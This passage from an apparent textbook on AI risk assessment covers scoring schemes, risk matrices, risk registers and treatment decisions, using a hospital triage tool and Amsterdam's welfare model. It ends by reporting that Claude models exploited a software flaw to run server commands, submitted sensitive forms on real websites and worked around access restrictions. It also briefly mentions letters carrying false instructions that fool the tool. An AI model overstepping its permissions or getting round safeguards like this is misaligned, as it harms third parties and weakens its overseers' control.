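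The practical case for handling attacks and faults together is stronger when responding to incidents. When strange labels appear, the nurse cannot tell whether an attack or a fault caused them, so she needs one number to call. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The participants saw a need to clarify what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

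Using separate specialists for safety and security still has advantages. A clinician knows how quickly sepsis becomes dangerous but may never think of a letter as a means of attack, while a specialist skilled at attacking systems may not know which delay would kill a patient. Their records also need different handling. Nurses should be able to read the hazard log, but a detailed account of an open security flaw could help someone exploit it. And if both teams share a single likelihood column, they can easily rate an attack as unlikely because none has happened before.

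Medical device makers have a model for combining security and safety assessments without merging them. *Principles for medical device security* (2016), a technical report from the American standards body AAMI, keeps security risk management separate from the ISO 14971 safety process. Each team passes on findings that affect the other, including new risks created by its controls. This seems the better arrangement for the hospital, provided that both teams work from the same description of the tool and the same list of harms to patients. A safety engineer who saw the letter filter before launch would probably ask how it handles urgent requests such as "please see this patient at once".

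## Turning findings into a rating

The hospital in our example now has four sets of findings about its triage tool that are hard to compare. The privacy officer has a list of information the tool should not receive. The bias assessors have a miss rate of 8% for one group and 4% for another, the safety engineers have a hazard log, and the security team has a folder of letters that fooled the tool. A rating turns findings like these into a short label, such as "high", which helps managers decide what to deal with first and who must approve the system. Assessors can produce a rating by adding up points for answers to a questionnaire, by combining likelihood and severity in a table, or by rating the effect on each of people's rights separately.

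### Adding up answers

Canada's federal questionnaire, the Canadian AIA, is scored by adding points. In the version dated 28 May 2026, each area has a maximum score.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
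| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a "raw impact score", which the tool expresses as a percentage of 169 points. A score of up to 25% puts a system at Level I (little to no impact), 26–50% at Level II (moderate), 51–75% at Level III (high) and 76% or more at Level IV (very high).

The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, and otherwise deducts nothing.

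Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% and therefore Level III. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 62 mitigation points gets the deduction. The score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which drops the system to Level II. With only 61 mitigation points, the system would stay at Level III.

A single point can therefore change the level, but most points make no difference to it. A department with 40 mitigation points gains nothing from earning ten more, and neither does one that already has 62. The deduction also changes the level only for systems just above a boundary. A raw score of 110 is 65%, which the deduction lowers to 55%, so that system stays at Level III even if the department earns every mitigation point. Mantelero objects that the Canadian government gives no evidence for either the 80% or the 15%.

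The weights are a more serious problem. The data questions carry up to 55 points and the impact questions up to 52, so the handling of data can count for slightly more than the effects on people. A system with the worst possible answers on both the decision and its impact, but no points elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, which is rated "moderate impact". A system that can seriously harm people usually handles personal information too, which adds points, but a harmful system that uses little data could still be rated too low.

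An older version, which Mantelero examined, had the same imbalance. Data accounted for 44 of its 126 risk points and impact for 42. On his broadest reading, at most 20 points concerned fundamental rights. He also could not find reasons for individual weights. For example, the older version added three points if clients were particularly vulnerable and four if the system would create barriers for people with disabilities, although disability is itself a form of vulnerability.

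The Government of Canada instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it has the opposite effect for risk questions, where missing information makes the system look safer. For example, a system with 88 points is at Level III, but it would score 84 and fall to Level II if four of those points depended on a fact that nobody had checked.

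According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments can now answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represents the clients and whether it contains biases, but they must explain why they are unsure. The explanation lets readers see what the department doesn't know, however the answer affects the score.

A change of wording in the same revision may matter more. Officials used to rate the impacts that a decision "will likely" have on people's health, and now they rate the impacts it "could have". Under the old wording, the hospital could truthfully answer "little to no impact", because the triage tool makes little difference to most of its 60,000 patients. The new wording prompts the hospital to consider the patient who could die. But the risk questions do not cover the system's overall error rate,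 so a tool that misses 5% of urgent patients and one that misses 25% could get the same score.

Addition still suits a government with many systems to sort, because it is quick and anyone can check the sum. Officials who give the same answers get the same result, although many answers are judgements, such as whether an impact is "moderate" or "high". The score is a reasonable guide to how much scrutiny a system needs, which is its main use in Canada, but it is a poor measure of how badly somebody could be hurt.

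### What each level requires

Some duties apply to every federal system within the directive's scope, such as consulting lawyers, testing and monitoring outcomes, and offering people a way to challenge a decision. Others increase with the level. The table shows the main ones as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed them. The government amended the directive in 2025, so departments should use the link provided with their results to find the current requirements.

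| Requirement (proposed, November 2024) | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The system may decide alone, but staff can overrule it | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also reasons for each client who is refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
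| Study of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, systems at the two lower levels needed no specific approval.

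In the example with a raw score of 90, software with the 62nd mitigation point could make final decisions about people on its own, and an assistant deputy minister could approve it. Without that point, a person would have to make each final decision and the deputy head would have to approve the system. That is a large difference to depend on one answer, particularly since the mitigation questions cover things like keeping a log of changes, which is useful but does not replace a human decision.

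A department cannot lower its level by meeting that level's requirements. The level changes only if the department completes a new AIA with updated information.

### A benefits model at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts a queue, as the triage tool does. When the department receives new information about an unemployment benefit claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. This has created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million in a year during the pandemic. The model looks at claims that have ended or are dormant and predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and give officers the rest.

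The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so its points cannot be converted to a percentage of 169. The model had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I. Of the 30 points, 18 came from questions about data and nine from questions about impact. Using data from several sources added four points, while the effect on claimants' economic interests, which the department rated as "little to no impact", added one.

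That rating may be right, because the sums could be small and the department will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. Officers also check a random sample of the "no change" cases. But the written reasons are weak. The department used the same paragraph to explain its answers on how long the impacts would last, on rights and freedoms, and on dignity and privacy. That paragraph describes how the model will reduce the backlog and does not mention any of those subjects.

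The only accuracy figure is hard to interpret. Employment and Social Development Canada reports that the model is 90% accurate at recognising claims where the benefit would stay the same. If this means that 90% of the "no change" labels are correct, recalculation would have changed the benefit for one in ten of the claims the department closes. If it means that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, the figure does not show how many underpaid people the model misses. The department itself named missing these people as the worst case.

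Two answers on the form also contradict each other. The department answered that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points, and that it was a closed system with no connections to others, which earned one mitigation point. Neither answer affected the level here, but a reviewer who looked only at the score would have missed the mistake.

### Likelihood and severity in a matrix

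A risk matrix rates a harm by its likelihood and severity. Assessors choose a level for each and find the rating in the cell where the two meet. Matrices range in size from three levels by three to six by four. Mantelero prefers four by four for AI, partly because an even number of levels leaves no middle one for an undecided assessor to choose.

The levels need careful definition. In 2021 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, proposed a method for the Council of Europe that scores severity partly by the number of people affected, with a lowest band of 1 to 10,000. The triage tool's 300 missed patients would fall in the same band as a single patient. Mantelero gives the example of a health system that discriminates against everyone with a rare disease. If only 5,000 people have it, the harm falls in the lowest band even though it affects the whole group. He would instead count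 the share of the group at risk. He also objects that the proposal treats catastrophic harms as always irreversible and serious harms as always reversible, when serious harms can be permanent too.

Even a matrix with good definitions can put harms in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, sets out the mathematics. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. It rates a harm "low" if both scores are in the lower half, "high" if both are in the upper half, and "medium" otherwise. The expected loss is likelihood times severity.

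| Harm (invented) | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| Rare and serious | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The harm with the largest expected loss gets the lowest rating. In all three rows, likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and for harms on that line this matrix gets every comparison between a "low" and a "medium" wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. Cox showed that such errors are a danger whenever more serious harms tend to be rarer, which is common. He also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because many different harms share a cell or a colour.

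One fair reply, where harms differ in kind, is that expected loss is the wrong test. Nobody has a scale on which death is 0.65 and humiliation 0.15, so many harms have no true order that a matrix could get wrong. A hospital might also reasonably put a rare death ahead of many short delays, even if a formula ranked the delays as worse. This reply does not justify using a matrix to compare harms the hospital can count, such as the number of urgent patients missed with two versions of the same tool. The hospital should compare those numbers directly.

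### Rating each right separately

Mantelero keeps the matrix but gives every affected right its own rating, and the Catalan data protection authority's combined template follows the same approach. The assessors judge four things about each right:

- probability, meaning how likely the adverse outcome is
- exposure, meaning how much of the group at risk the system could affect
- gravity, meaning how badly the outcome would damage the right, taking account of vulnerable people and those who depend on the service
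- effort, meaning how hard it would be to overcome the damage and reverse it

Assessors combine probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity. They then combine likelihood and severity into the rating for that right, using words at every step, from "low" to "very high". Mantelero points out that a sensor can give a room's temperature as an exact number, but nothing can measure how far a credit-scoring system discriminates as exactly.

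He leaves the design of the matrix to the experts doing the assessment, because AI systems and their settings vary so much. The hospital might use this one for all three combinations.

| Invented matrix | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **High** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

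Before the nurse's review, its ratings could look like this. Group B is again the patients who do not speak the country's main language at home.

| Triage tool (invented ratings) | Health | Non-discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcome | An urgent patient waits because of a wrong label | An urgent patient in group B waits when a similar one in group A would not | The supplier's staff read details the sorting did not need |
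| Probability | Medium, since the tool misses 5% | Medium, since it misses 8%, against 4% in group A | Low, since the supplier deletes its copies promptly |
| Exposure | Very high, since it sorts every urgent patient | Very high, since it sorts everyone in group B | Very high, since it reads every patient's letter |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **High** | **Medium** |
| Gravity | Very high, as patients may die | High, as they cannot do without the service | Medium, as most would feel distress |
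| Effort to reverse | Very high, and often impossible | High, as the supplier must collect new data and retrain | High, as nobody can take back what others have read |
| **Severity** | **Very high** | **High** | **Medium** |
| **Rating** | **Very high** | **High** | **Medium** |

The assessors then rate each right again with the controls in place. If nurses catch 80% of the tool's misses, 60 of the 6,000 urgent patients (1%) still wait. The assessors might now call the probability low, which would lower the likelihood to medium and the rating for health from "very high" to "high". Severity does not change, because the review does not help patients whose wrong labels the nurses don't correct. Mantelero counts only a fall in likelihood as mitigation, arguing that reducing severity would mean accepting that some damage to the right remains.

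The new rating depends on the 80% figure. If nurses catch only half the misses at night, 2.5% of urgent night patients keep waiting, and the assessors have to decide whether that is still "low". Mantelero would keep numbers out of the ratings, but a count is still the best evidence for a label, so the hospital should write down roughly what number each label starts at.

Letting assessors design the matrix also lets them influence the rating. Suppose the hospital changed one cell, so that "medium" crossed with "very high" gave "medium" instead of "high". The likelihood of harm to health before the nurse's review would then be medium. Crossing that with very high severity would use the same cell again, so the rating would drop from "very high" to "medium" with no change to the tool or the patients. Mantelero expects assessors to record every choice they make in designing a matrix. The hospital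 should also settle the matrix before anyone rates anything, and have somebody outside the project approve it. A standard matrix would be harder to manipulate and would let outsiders compare hospitals, though it would fit some systems badly.

Mantelero reports positive feedback on his four variables from three meetings of human rights and AI experts between 2022 and 2024, one run by the Catalan authority. This suggests that practitioners find the method usable, but it is not evidence that two teams would rate the same system alike.

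### When raters disagree

Different assessors may not give the same system the same rating. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), Ball and Watt found that people rated the same hazards in public leisure and travel vastly differently, and that large differences remained after the raters had spent a long time learning and reflecting. They traced much of this variation to the raters' differing beliefs and worldviews. Ball and Watt did not study AI systems, but terms like "gravity of prejudice" leave at least as much room for disagreement as the danger of a playground.

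Using points does not remove the assessor's judgment. An official who picks "moderate" from a list and one who picks "high" will get different scores on the Canadian assessment, and the total does not show that they disagreed. A result of 76.5 points looks like a measurement, but it is based mostly on opinion, and the decimal comes from the 15% deduction. Words are less misleading but can conceal just as much, since two assessors may both write "high" when one has in mind a few lost hours and the other a permanent injury.

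The hospital can reduce the scatter in ratings by giving each label an example, such as "high gravity: a patient needs an operation that earlier treatment would have avoided". It could also have an emergency doctor, a nurse and a patients' representative rate each right independently before comparing answers. If the doctor rates the probability of harm as low because she believes the nurses catch nearly everything, the hospital can settle the matter by following up patients. If the patients' representative considers a leaked psychiatric history graver than the doctor does, more data will not resolve the disagreement. The assessment should then give both ratings and the reasons for them, because averaging "medium" and "very high" would produce a rating that neither person holds.

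### Trading one right against another

Mantelero keeps the ratings apart mainly because the law treats each right as independent. A discriminatory credit-scoring system does not become acceptable because it protects personal data well, but an index that combined the two ratings would let good data protection offset the discrimination.

He accepts that rights can conflict and that a court or an organisation must then balance them, but this balancing comes after the rating and does not alter it. A right at high risk stays at high risk, and the assessors record separately why a competing interest or a legal requirement justifies that risk. He criticises a Dutch government model for weighing rights against an algorithm's effectiveness in general. Tracking drivers in real time, for example, may well make traffic management cheaper without protecting anybody's rights.

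Mantelero cites the lawyers Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who argue that data processing cannot lawfully go ahead at all if it would clearly violate a fundamental right. On their view, an impact assessment under data protection law is only for borderline cases.

A hospital might answer that it trades rights every day and cannot stop. Suppose it tests the triage tool with patients' old psychiatric notes and finds that the tool misses 280 urgent patients a year instead of 300, before the nurse's review. Using the notes would help those 20 people but would take some privacy from everyone who has such notes. Refusing to choose would leave the notes out by default, and the tool would still miss those 20 people.

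That answer is right about the choice but does not justify adding up the ratings. The hospital can decide that the notes are worth using and explain why, so a patient who disagrees can challenge its reasons. If it reported only that a combined score had improved from 61 to 58, she would have no reasons to challenge.

The same example shows a weakness in separate ratings. A miss rate of 4.7% is still "medium", so the rating for health stays at "very high" with or without the notes. Somebody could lose a job over a leaked psychiatric history, so the assessors might raise the gravity for privacy to "very high", which would take the privacy rating from "medium" to "high". The labels alone would then show a loss of privacy and no benefit. The hospital therefore has to report the 20 patients alongside the labels, because the matrix is too coarse to show them.

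### Combining the four lenses

A manager may want to combine separate ratings for privacy, bias, safety and security into one figure for the whole tool, but averaging them can hide a severe risk. On a scale of 1 to 4, a tool that scores 4 for safety because it could kill people, 2 for bias and 1 for each of the others has an average of 2, the same as a tool with a moderate problem in every area.

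Adding the scores without dividing has the same fault, and it can also count the same patient more than once. The tool misses 60 more patients in group B than it would at group A's miss rate. Those patients appear in the bias findings because the tool treats their group worse, and in the safety findings because they wait. A sum would count them twice, or possibly three times if someone also tampered with their letters. Separate ratings for health and non-discrimination can both include the same patient because nobody adds the ratings together.

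The safety and security teams also judge likelihood differently, so a "2" from one does not mean the same as a "2" from the other. The total would also depend on how finely each team divides the risks it lists. If the security team lists 20 ways to tamper with a letter and the safety team lists one hazard, "an urgent patient waits", adding up all the entries would make the tool look mainly like a security problem.

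It is better to group the findings by their effect on people. The entry for health would cover every way an urgent patient could end up waiting, whether the cause is unfamiliar handwriting, a missing page, a false instruction in someone else's letter or a locked server. Each team would contribute its evidence, and the assessors would rate the harm once. They would do the same for non-discrimination and privacy. A security finding that affects nobody outside the hospital, such as the theft of an expensive model, would go to the general risk assessment unless the thief could use the copy to hurt patients.

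If a form requires a single label, the highest of the separate ratings is the safest choice, because good results elsewhere cannot lower it. But many systems in a hospital will then be labelled "very high", and a manager cannot use that label to decide which to examine first. To decide, she needs the rating for each right, the counts behind it, and whether it is a guess. If nobody has measured how many errors the nurses catch at night, the assessors should write "not known" and keep the higher rating until somebody has, which is the reverse of the Canadian rule for unknown risks.

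## Recording risks and deciding whether to mitigate, accept, avoid or close them

After rating a harm, the hospital has to decide what to do about it, put someone in charge, and check later whether the decision worked. It records all this in a risk register, which has one entry for each risk. The NHS hazard log is a risk register that covers only clinical safety.

### The fields of a register

Suppose the hospital responds to the triage tool's errors by lowering the score at which the tool marks a patient "urgent", and this cuts misses from 300 a year to 150. If nurses still catch 80% of them, the number of urgent patients left waiting falls from 60 a year to 30. The register entry for this change could be nearly useless or quite helpful, depending on who writes it.

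| Field | Vague entry | Usable entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI error | The tool gives too little weight to symptoms late in a letter, and the nurse trusts its label |
| Event | Wrong output | The tool marks an urgent patient "can wait" and the nurse leaves the label in place |
| Harm | Patient safety | Treatment comes too late, and the patient dies or is permanently disabled |
| People affected | Patients | 6,000 urgent patients a year, especially those in group B |
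| Inherent rating | Medium | Very high: the tool misses 300 a year |
| Controls | Human in the loop | Lower cut-off, in place since 1 March; a nurse reviews every label |
| Residual rating | Low | High: 30 a year keep waiting if nurses catch 80% |
| Owner | The AI team | The head of emergency nursing, by name |
| Decision | Monitor | Mitigate; the medical director accepts the remainder until the review |
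| Evidence | Supplier's assurance | Results of both cut-offs on last year's cases; follow-up of patients marked "can wait" |
| Review date | Ongoing | 1 June, or as soon as nurses catch fewer than 70% |
| Status | Closed | Open |

Cause, event and harm have separate fields because each can be controlled in a different way. The supplier can address the cause by retraining the tool, the nurse can interrupt the event, and a colleague who rechecks the waiting room can limit the harm if the first two controls fail.

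The entry keeps the inherent rating after the controls are in place, to show how much depends on them. The residual rating was "high" when 60 patients were still waiting and is still "high" at 30, so the entry needs to include the number of patients as well as the rating. It should also mark each control as planned, in place or tested, and only tested controls should lower the rating.

The risk's owner should be one person who can change the rota or switch the tool off. If the owner is "the AI team", each member can assume that someone else is checking. "Monitor" is a poor decision to record because it leaves open what the hospital will do if the figures get worse.

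Gathering evidence takes longer than project plans usually allow. At 150 misses a year, the hospital would have only about 12 cases after a month to check whether nurses corrected the label. If they corrected 10, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. After a year, 120 corrections out of 150 would narrow the range to 73% to 86%. The hospital could get an answer sooner by testing nurses on past letters with known outcomes, but nurses who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

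The trigger in the review field is 70%, which gives the owner some warning before the share of misses that nurses catch falls to 60%. At that point, 60 of the 150 missed patients would keep waiting, as many as before the hospital changed the cut-off.

### What the lower cut-off does to other patients

Of the 150 remaining misses, 90 are in group A and 60 in group B, the patients who do not speak the country's main language at home. The miss rates have fallen to 2% and 4%, so an urgent patient in group B is still twice as likely to be missed. The change has helped group B, where the higher miss rate now accounts for 30 extra missed patients, down from 60. But the unequal treatment needs its own entry, owner and measures, such as an interpreter on arrival. Otherwise the hospital could report the health risk as mitigated and never return to the gap.

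The lower cut-off also causes more false alarms. Suppose the number of non-urgent patients wrongly marked "urgent" rises from 3,300 to 5,400 a year. That is 2,100 more, or 70 for each of the 30 urgent patients who no longer wait. Most of the people queued behind these false alarms just wait longer, so the lower cut-off is probably worthwhile. But on a crowded night some of those people will be urgent cases themselves, so this side effect belongs in the register too.

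### Avoid, mitigate, share or accept

An organisation avoids a risk by giving up the activity that creates it, either entirely or only in the cases where the risk arises. Avoidance is appropriate when the harm is severe and no control has been shown to work, or when there is a safer way to do the same job. The hospital could reject the tool, or keep it but have the nurse sort handwritten letters. Avoidance can also do harm. If nurses sorting by hand used to miss 100 urgent patients a year and the tool misses 30, dropping the tool would make patients less safe.

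Mitigation lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. It is appropriate when a control works, someone will maintain it, and the remaining risk is tolerable.

An organisation shares a risk when another party takes on part of it, usually through insurance or a contract. Sharing suits financial losses that would be too large for one organisation to bear.

Accepting a risk means knowingly leaving it as it is. This is reasonable if the harm is small, or if reducing it further would harm the affected people more than it would help them. A slightly longer wait for a patient with a sprained ankle might qualify. The record needs to include the reason for accepting the risk, the name of the person who accepted it and the date the acceptance ends, so that people can later distinguish the decision from neglect.

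ISO 31000 also lists the option of taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity. An investor can sensibly do this with her own money. In an impact assessment, however, a hospital may gain from the opportunity while its patients bear the risk, so the hospital should use this option only if those same patients stand to gain.

### Why insurance does not reduce the harm

If an insurance policy pays 90% of every claim, the hospital's loss from claims falls by 90%, but 30 urgent patients a year still wait too long. The hospital can lower the residual rating in its general risk assessment but should leave the rating in the impact assessment unchanged.

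Insurance helps some injured patients by making it more likely that there is money to compensate them. But a patient can claim only if she finds out that somebody misjudged her case, and compensation does not restore the use of a limb.

A contract in which the supplier agrees to pay the hospital's legal costs works in the same way. Other clauses in the contract can reduce the harm itself, for example by requiring the supplier to fix a dangerous fault within two days. An insurer can also reduce harm by refusing cover unless someone rechecks the waiting room every half hour. The hospital should record such measures as mitigation because they change what happens to patients.

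### The order of measures in Article 9(5)

The EU AI Act will restrict how providers of high-risk systems choose risk measures once its duties apply to them. Under Article 9(5), quoted on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as "technically feasible". It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

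To reduce the gap between groups A and B, the supplier would first retrain the tool on more letters about patients like those in group B. If a gap remained, it could have the tool request an interpreter whenever a letter was too vague to sort. It would then state the remaining gap in the instructions for use. Starting with this warning would be the wrong order, even if the warning was accurate.

The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand, and the choice of threshold can decide whether the system passes. With the lower cut-off, the triage tool catches 97.5% of urgent patients overall but only 96% in group B. It would therefore pass a 97% threshold applied to the whole hospital but fail if the same threshold applied to each group.

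Article 9(5) also requires that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall judgement matters because ten hazards that each leave five patients waiting may look tolerable when judged separately. The article doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides, so in practice the provider judges first. Mantelero sees the word "acceptable" as a policy choice by lawmakers, who accepted some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of investment in AI.

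*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets acceptable residual risk in terms of precaution, proportionality and the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, that principle obliges an organisation to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. The Act's phrase "technically feasible" has no such limit, and read literally it could oblige a supplier to keep retraining a model for smaller and smaller gains. The British principle is more workable, but it lets a supplier weigh its own costs against other people's injuries, so somebody outside the company should be able to check the calculation.

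### NIST's Manage function

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use, has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Risk treatment falls under Manage. The organisation first decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed, which is not a separate step in Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act. It then ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and plans whether to mitigate, transfer (share), avoid or accept the most important ones.

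Under Manage, organisations also consider alternatives that do not use AI, prepare for unforeseen risks, monitor risks from suppliers, and keep monitoring the system after launch. They also make sure someone can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The hospital could, for instance, name the person on each shift who can turn off the triage tool.

Unlike Article 9(5), the framework does not rank design changes above warnings. Its step on residual risk covers only the system's end users and those who acquire it. This leaves out triage patients, because the hospital acquires the tool and the nurse uses it. A hospital that follows the framework should therefore add patients to that step.

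### Who may accept a risk for other people

When a hospital accepts the risk of errors by the triage tool, it does so on behalf of its emergency patients. Before an operation, a surgeon explains the risks and the patient decides whether to accept them, but nobody asks emergency patients whether they accept the tool's error rate, and many would be too ill to answer. The hospital also has a conflict of interest because it gains from a faster queue.

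*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that decisions about which risks are acceptable need "civic legitimacy". It says regulators should take part in these decisions or give detailed guidance, and affected people should have a real say. The article discusses the Commission's 2021 draft, but its argument still applies because the final Act also leaves "acceptable" undefined.

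Organisations benefit from separating the people who manage a risk from those who check their work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code under which developers of general-purpose AI models must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A hospital could adapt this by having its board oversee the risk, the head of emergency nursing own it, the clinical safety officer monitor it, and an auditor from outside the project check the others' work. The code also requires developers to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The head of emergency nursing would likewise need a budget for interpreters to manage the risk effectively.

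Whoever accepts the risk should be senior enough to stop the tool and should have no bonus or promotion that depends on its launch. The more serious the residual risk, the more senior that person should be. There are also limits on what anyone at the hospital can accept, since unlawful discrimination remains unlawful even if a director approves it.

It is harder to say how much power patients' representatives should have. They speak for the people who bear the risk, which is a good argument for giving them a veto. But a few representatives cannot consent for 60,000 people, and vetoing a tool that worked better than the old method would harm other patients. A reasonable compromise would let them refer a decision to the board, which would have to publish a written reply.

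### Closing and reopening an entry

Accepting a risk is a decision, whereas "closed" is the status of an entry that needs no further action. An accepted risk can still have an open entry. The medical director has accepted the risk to the 30 patients only until the next review, so that entry stays open.

There are four good reasons to close an entry:

- The source of the risk has gone, for example because the hospital no longer uses the feature that caused it.
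- Tests have shown that a control works, the remaining risk is within the hospital's limits, and routine monitoring would reveal a failure.
- Someone with the authority to do so has accepted the residual risk, and no action or review is outstanding.
- The entry duplicates another. The surviving entry takes over its causes, evidence and people affected, and the closed one points to it.

A planned control is not a good reason to close a risk, because nobody knows yet whether it will work. Suppose the hospital intends to recheck waiting patients every half hour, and the project manager closes the entry on the Friday before launch. If the night shift turns out to be too busy for the checks, the register will list the risk as closed even though patients still face it. A deadline is not a good reason either, since the launch date doesn't affect how many patients the tool misses. If the hospital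 has to launch before it has evidence that the checks work, it is more honest to leave the entry open and have someone with authority accept the risk for a short, stated period.

A year without complaints is also weak evidence, since patients may not know that a tool sorted them.

A closed entry should stay in the register with its history so that staff can reopen it if the source of the risk returns, a control fails or changes, an incident occurs, or the hospital starts using the tool on different patients. If staff closed an entry because an attack needed a specialist, they should reopen it when the attack no longer needs one. They should also reopen an accepted risk if the figures behind the acceptance turn out to be wrong. ISO/IEC 42005 treats approval and later monitoring as separate parts of the assessment process, which fits with treating approval as provisional.

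Two more entries from the triage register show how treatment and status differ.

| Field | Use of labels on the wards (invented) | Label beside the wrong name (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ward managers can see the triage labels | The screen fetches the name and the label separately |
| Event | A manager uses the labels to decide who gets a bed | A nurse switches patients quickly and sees the previous patient's label |
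| Harm | A sicker patient goes without a bed | An urgent patient waits |
| People affected | Patients who need a ward bed | Any emergency patient |
| Inherent rating | High | High |
| Controls | Labels hidden outside the emergency department | Name and label now arrive together, or the screen stays blank |
| Residual rating | Low, if managers do not get the labels another way | No longer applies, as the supplier has removed the cause |
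| Owner | Head of bed management | Clinical safety officer |
| Decision | Avoid: use the tool only for sorting on arrival | Mitigate through a design change |
| Evidence | Access settings; checks of how wards allocate beds | Review of the new design; 10,000 test switches without an error |
| Review date | In three months | At the next change to the screen |
| Status | Open | Closed |

The hospital has avoided the risk on the wards by narrowing the tool's use. The entry stays open because a manager who found the labels useful might phone the triage desk and ask for them. The owner can check after three months whether that has happened.

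The stronger reason for closing the entry on mismatched names is that the new screen can no longer show a name with a label from another record. The tests alone would not justify closing it, because 10,000 switches without an error are statistically compatible with a fault rate of three in 10,000, which would affect 18 of the hospital's 60,000 patients a year. If the supplier later redesigns the screen, that reason no longer applies and the clinical safety officer should reopen the entry.

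### Amsterdam abandons Smart Check

Amsterdam chose to avoid a risk when it gave up Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model scored each application on 15 features and flagged those that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to a meeting or visit their homes, though a flag did not mean that the city refused the application.

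The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city tried to mitigate this by giving some training cases more weight than others, depending on nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

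From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and new biases appeared. Applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, and the chance that one would find a problem stayed almost the same. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the model.

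The city could have tried again. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have reduced the number of people flagged. The bias was harder to fix, because correcting it for one group could make it worse for another. Full-time parents, for example, were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city had good reason to stop, because there was no gain in accuracy to offset these harms.

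Stopping had also been a possible outcome from the start. In its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city committed to deciding after the pilot whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's residents. According to Lighthouse Reports, a council of welfare recipients sharply criticised the project when consulted. The city went ahead with the pilot anyway, accepting the risk on the recipients' behalf.

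Dropping the model did not make the selection of applicants fair. In the city's earlier comparison, women were also more likely than men to be wrongly investigated when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The city could not compare the two methods during the pilot because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the city had left a random share of applications with the caseworkers, it would have known more about the process it was keeping. The caseworkers' screening therefore needs its own entry in the risk register.

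### Anthropic suspends live internet access

Anthropic made a narrower decision in October 2026 and set a condition for reversing it. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

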